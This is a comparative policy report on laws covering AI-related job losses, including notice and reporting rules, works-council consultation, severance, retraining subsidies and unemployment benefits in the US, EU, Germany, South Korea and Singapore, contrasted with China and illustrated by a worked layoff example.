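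The bill's first version would have required 90 days' notice whenever technology displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less, according to the summary of successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). At employers with more than 100 workers, displaced staff would have had the first chance at other jobs in the company. An employer also couldn't have dismissed them during the notice period without good cause. This would have been close to a compulsory version of China's unemployment buffer period. Legislators cut the notice to 60 days and then removed these protections.

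They also removed a requirement that employers tell the state when AI led them to permanently stop hiring for an occupation. This was the most original part of the bill, because it would have covered jobs that disappear without a layoff. The final law only calls for the state's employment department to report on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028. The report may recommend this kind of notice.

New York could be the first to require private firms to report AI's effects on their workforce. In June 2026 both houses of its legislature passed a bill that would require annual reports from firms with more than 50 employees, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效 企業恐面臨生成式AI與勞工報告新規* (林, 2026) explains that the reports would cover layoffs, shorter hours, new hires and vacancies left unfilled because of AI. A firm that didn't report would have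 90 days to comply before it could be fined up to $500 a day. In late August the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Hochul does not appear to have signed or vetoed it since.

Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in layoff notices whether the cuts are related to AI, so it is too early to tell whether employers there answer more openly than those in New York.

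### The federal bills

The US Congress has not passed a law on reporting AI layoffs. The best-known proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Labor would collect figures from companies and federal agencies on layoffs linked to AI and publish the totals. Three House members introduced their own version in June 2026. Warner also has a weaker bill, the Workforce Transparency Act, that would make reporting voluntary. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists that bill as being with a Senate committee.

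A longer draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would add AI to the federal WARN notice. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), employers would have to disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoffs, estimate the percentage of job losses due to AI and describe any retraining they had tried first. The draft would protect employers who make the estimate in good faith, which would also make a self-serving estimate hard to challenge.

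Other bills address funding and benefits for workers. *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's September proposal for a federal trust fund for workers, to which the companies that benefit most from AI would contribute. In October Senator Ron Wyden proposed federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits. His bill would let people draw benefits for 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with the current standard of up to 26 weeks, according to Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026). That threshold is about twice the current American unemployment rate, so job losses confined to office work might never raise unemployment enough to trigger the extension.

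GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on AI and jobs in the year to March 2026, mostly about collecting data and supporting training. It raises doubts about whether employers can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether training pilots could grow quickly enough in a severe shock. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

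### European consultation

The European Union's main rule is the 1998 collective redundancies directive, which each member state has turned into national law. Each country chooses one of two thresholds for when it applies. The first is 30 planned redundancies within 30 days at a site with at least 300 staff, with lower thresholds for smaller sites. The second is 20 redundancies within 90 days.

The employer must consult workers' representatives while it is still considering the cuts, "with a view to reaching an agreement". It must tell them in writing why it plans the cuts, how many there will be, when they will happen and how it will choose whom to dismiss. The talks must cover ways to avoid the redundancies or soften their effects, such as retraining. The employer must also notify a public authority, and the redundancies can't take effect for at least 30 days after that. In 2005 the EU's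 Court of Justice ruled in a German case, *Junk*, that an employer can't send out dismissal letters until it has finished the consultation and notified the authority.

The directive doesn't entitle workers to severance or let them veto the cuts. If the two sides negotiate honestly and fail to agree, the employer can go ahead.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does little about jobs lost to AI. It sets strict rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that employers use to recruit people, monitor their performance or help decide whom to promote or dismiss. Replacing workers does not by itself make a system high-risk, so one that does the work of 200 clerks would usually not fall under these rules.

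The EU's AI Act will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk AI system at work. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to delay it until December 2027. The act also requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights, which covers matters such as discrimination but not the number of jobs. Member states can still protect workers more strongly, and Germany already did.

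### What a German works council can do

Employees in Germany can elect a works council to represent them within their firm. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer must inform the council in good time about plans to use AI and discuss the effects on staff with it. The German parliament added AI to this provision by name in 2021 and made it easier for councils to bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense.

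The council's powers vary with the subject:

- It can block software that could monitor employees' behaviour or performance until the employer agrees terms or a conciliation board decides. Since most office software logs what people do, this gives the council leverage over many AI systems.
- If new technology leaves employees without the skills for their jobs, it has an equal say over training.
- Before a major reorganisation in a firm with more than 20 employees, it can insist on negotiations. It can't stop the reorganisation, but it can usually force the employer to accept a "social plan", a binding agreement on severance and other help.

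The last of these is the most valuable in a layoff, because Germany has no general right to severance. A common formula in negotiations is half a month's pay for each year of service, and strong councils often get more.

German law accepts automation as a reason for dismissal more readily than the Chinese court rulings do. A German employer can dismiss someone for "urgent operational requirements", and courts generally accept the decision to automate unless it is arbitrary. The employer must then show that the job has gone and that it has no other suitable post, including one the worker could do after reasonable retraining. It must also take account of age, length of service, dependants and disability when choosing whom to dismiss. Judges in Hangzhou and Guangzhou ruled that a company's choice to adopt AI was not a valid reason for dismissal.

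The German system is weaker where employees have not set up a works council, and fewer than half of private-sector employees have one. At a start-up without one, the employer must still follow dismissal law and notify the authorities of mass layoffs, but nobody can demand a social plan.

Germany also has a scheme much like China's unemployment buffer period. In a large layoff, workers can move to a "transfer company" for up to 12 months while they train and look for work. The Federal Employment Agency pays 60% of their lost net wages, or 67% if they have children. The old employer covers the social insurance contributions and often tops up the pay. Firms don't have to offer this, but works councils frequently negotiate it. Unlike the Chinese scheme, the German one has a set time limit, rate of pay and source of funding.

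A newer scheme is meant to prevent layoffs. Since April 2024, the agency has been able to pay the same percentages to employees who retrain for another job at their own firm, while the employer pays for the course. Larger firms qualify only if at least 20% of their staff need retraining because of structural change.

### South Korea: severance, and a new right to strike

South Korean employers can lay people off for business reasons only if they urgently need to, have tried to avoid it and choose fairly whom to lay off. They must inform workers' representatives 50 days beforehand and consult them. If they hire for the same work within three years, they must first offer the jobs to the people they laid off. In China that period is six months.

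South Korean firms with at least 30 employees must also have a council of workers and managers. Among other subjects, the council must discuss new technology and the principles for any retraining and dismissals that result from it. This resembles the German rule, but the Korean council can't force the employer to agree to a social plan.

South Korea's "Yellow Envelope" amendments, which took effect in March 2026, widened lawful labor disputes to include management decisions that affect working conditions. Unions can therefore strike over layoffs caused by AI with much less legal risk than before. It is less clear how far the law covers the decision to buy the technology, and courts will probably have to settle that.

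Early warnings that AI will replace a job are also safer for workers in South Korea than in China, where people who resign normally get no severance. A Korean employee with at least a year's service gets about 30 days' wages for each year worked, even after resigning, so a clerk who hears that AI will take over their work can accept another job without losing the money.

The main training scheme, the National Tomorrow Learning Card, gives people 3 million to 5 million won to spend on approved courses over five years. The maximum is a little over two months' full-time pay at the minimum wage. About a million people a year use the scheme, including people with jobs. The government also pays most or all of the fees for intensive digital courses taken through it.

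South Korea's unemployment benefit is set at 60% of the previous wage for 120 to 270 days, but in 2026 the floor for a full-time worker was 66,048 won a day and the ceiling was 68,100. Almost everyone therefore gets about 2 million won a month, and a laid-off software engineer gets hardly more a month than a shop assistant, much as in Chengdu. About 1.7 million people drew the benefit in 2024.

### Singapore: easy layoffs, generous courses

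Singapore makes it easy to dismiss people and spends heavily on retraining them. Severance depends on the contract or on negotiation. A joint advisory from the government, employers and unions recommends two weeks' to one month's pay per year of service for people who have worked at a firm for at least two years. Employers with at least ten staff must tell the Ministry of Manpower about any layoff, even of one person, within five working days of informing the employee. This gives the ministry a much fuller count than a rule for mass layoffs would, but the reports come too late to prevent the layoffs.

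Singapore's training system centres on the SkillsFuture programme. Since May 2024, citizens aged 40 and over have had a S$4,000 credit for job-related courses. Those who study full time on an approved long course can also claim half their previous income, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to 24 months. In 2024, about 555,000 people in a country of six million took courses supported by the national skills agency. Most already had jobs, and many of the courses were short.

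Singapore's allowance replaces part of a worker's lost wages during retraining, while the Chinese subsidy pays only for the course. A 45-year-old Singaporean who earned S$4,000 a month would get S$2,000 a month while retraining. A 35-year-old on the same wage wouldn't qualify, though AI may well threaten younger office workers first.

Singapore had no general unemployment benefit until April 2025. It now pays up to S$6,000 over six months to people who lost their jobs involuntarily and had earned no more than S$5,000 a month, a limit that excludes many laid-off professionals. Monthly payments start at S$1,500 and fall to S$750, and claimants must show they are looking for work or training. The government expected about 60,000 people a year to qualify.

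### Replacing 200 of 1,000 office staff

Suppose a firm employs 1,000 office staff at one site in each of three countries. On 1 March it orders an AI system that will be ready on 1 July, after which it will no longer need 200 people who have each worked there for six years. In Germany, the firm holds talks with the staff's works council until the end of June. Chinese courts have not yet settled whether AI is a valid ground for a mass layoff, but the Chinese column is based on the assumption that they accept it.

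| | China | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the firm plans the system | No duty; the guidelines encourage an early warning | Inform the works council and discuss the effects on staff | No general duty |
| Before the layoffs | By 1 June, explain the situation, hear staff or the union, and report to the authorities | Negotiate a social plan, notify the Employment Agency, then give two months' notice | In California, give 60 days' notice by 2 May; elsewhere it depends on the thresholds |
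| Likely last day at work | 1 July | 30 September | 1 July |
| Severance for each person | Six months' wages, by law | About three months' wages, by negotiation | None under federal law |
| Longest standard unemployment benefit | 18 months at a flat rate | 12 months at 60–67% of net pay, longer for older workers | Usually 26 weeks |

In the United States, whether federal law requires notice depends on how the firm organises its work. The 200 people are only 20% of the site and fewer than 500, so dismissing them doesn't count as a mass layoff. The firm must still give 60 days' notice if they make up a whole customer-service unit that closes, but if they are spread across ten departments, it can dismiss them all on 1 July without notice. New York makes a similar distinction but requires 90 days' notice. California requires notice in both cases. New Jersey goes further and requires a week's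 pay for each year of service, which is six weeks' pay per person here.

China's statutory severance is the most expensive, at 1,200 monthly wages in total, compared with 600 under the common German formula. But the German firm also pays the 200 people for three months after the system is ready, which costs another 600 monthly wages and makes the two totals equal. A German firm that began talks in December could avoid most of the extra wages, while one that had a dispute with its works council might pay far more.

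The German employees can use those months to bargain. Their council might persuade the firm to retrain 80 people for other work and cut some of the remaining jobs through natural turnover. Exactly 20% of the staff are affected, so the firm could apply for the agency's wage support during retraining. If all 200 still lost their jobs within four months, that would meet the threshold for an EU fund for workers hit by globalisation or automation, and the German government could apply for help.

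China, Germany and the United States all pay unemployment benefits from shared insurance funds. In China and Germany, employers and workers both contribute, and a firm doesn't pay a higher rate because it has dismissed people. American states mostly tax only employers, and a firm's rate tends to rise after its former staff claim benefits. In principle, this makes a firm that automates pay for some of the harm from the job losses, but the charge can be small. California's tax cannot exceed $434 per worker a year, so a firm that cut 200 of its 1,000 jobs would pay at most about $347,000 a year for its remaining staff. If all 200 dismissed workers drew the state's maximum of $450 a week for 26 weeks, their benefits would cost $2.34 million.

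### Is China's advance assessment unusual?

China's employment-risk assessment is unusual because officials would assess individual AI projects before companies put them into use. None of the other four countries has a comparable national procedure for private projects.

South Korea comes closest, as its labour ministry has had the power for more than a decade to assess how government policies affect employment. A state-funded research institute does much of this work. A law in force since 2024 extends the idea to industrial change, including digitalisation, so that officials can plan support for an industry before jobs are lost. These studies cover policies and whole industries, so a city could not use them to predict how 1,000 driverless taxis would affect its drivers.

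American states have focused on reporting job losses as they happen, but New York also has a December 2024 law that protects state agencies' employees from losing their jobs or hours to AI. The law protects workers much more firmly than an assessment would, but it covers only the public sector.

The German consultation happens at about the same stage as the Chinese assessment and would often be more useful to office workers. A German insurer with a works council has to consult the council about a new claims system, but the Chinese assessment probably would not cover an insurer that buys the same software. The works council also has more reason to ask difficult questions than an official with an AI adoption target.

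The Chinese approach has one advantage over the German one, which is that it can consider workers outside the firm using AI. A German works council represents only its own firm's employees, so it can't help taxi drivers who lose passengers to another company's driverless cars. Chinese officials assessing the driverless car project could take those drivers into account, although the drivers couldn't make them do so.
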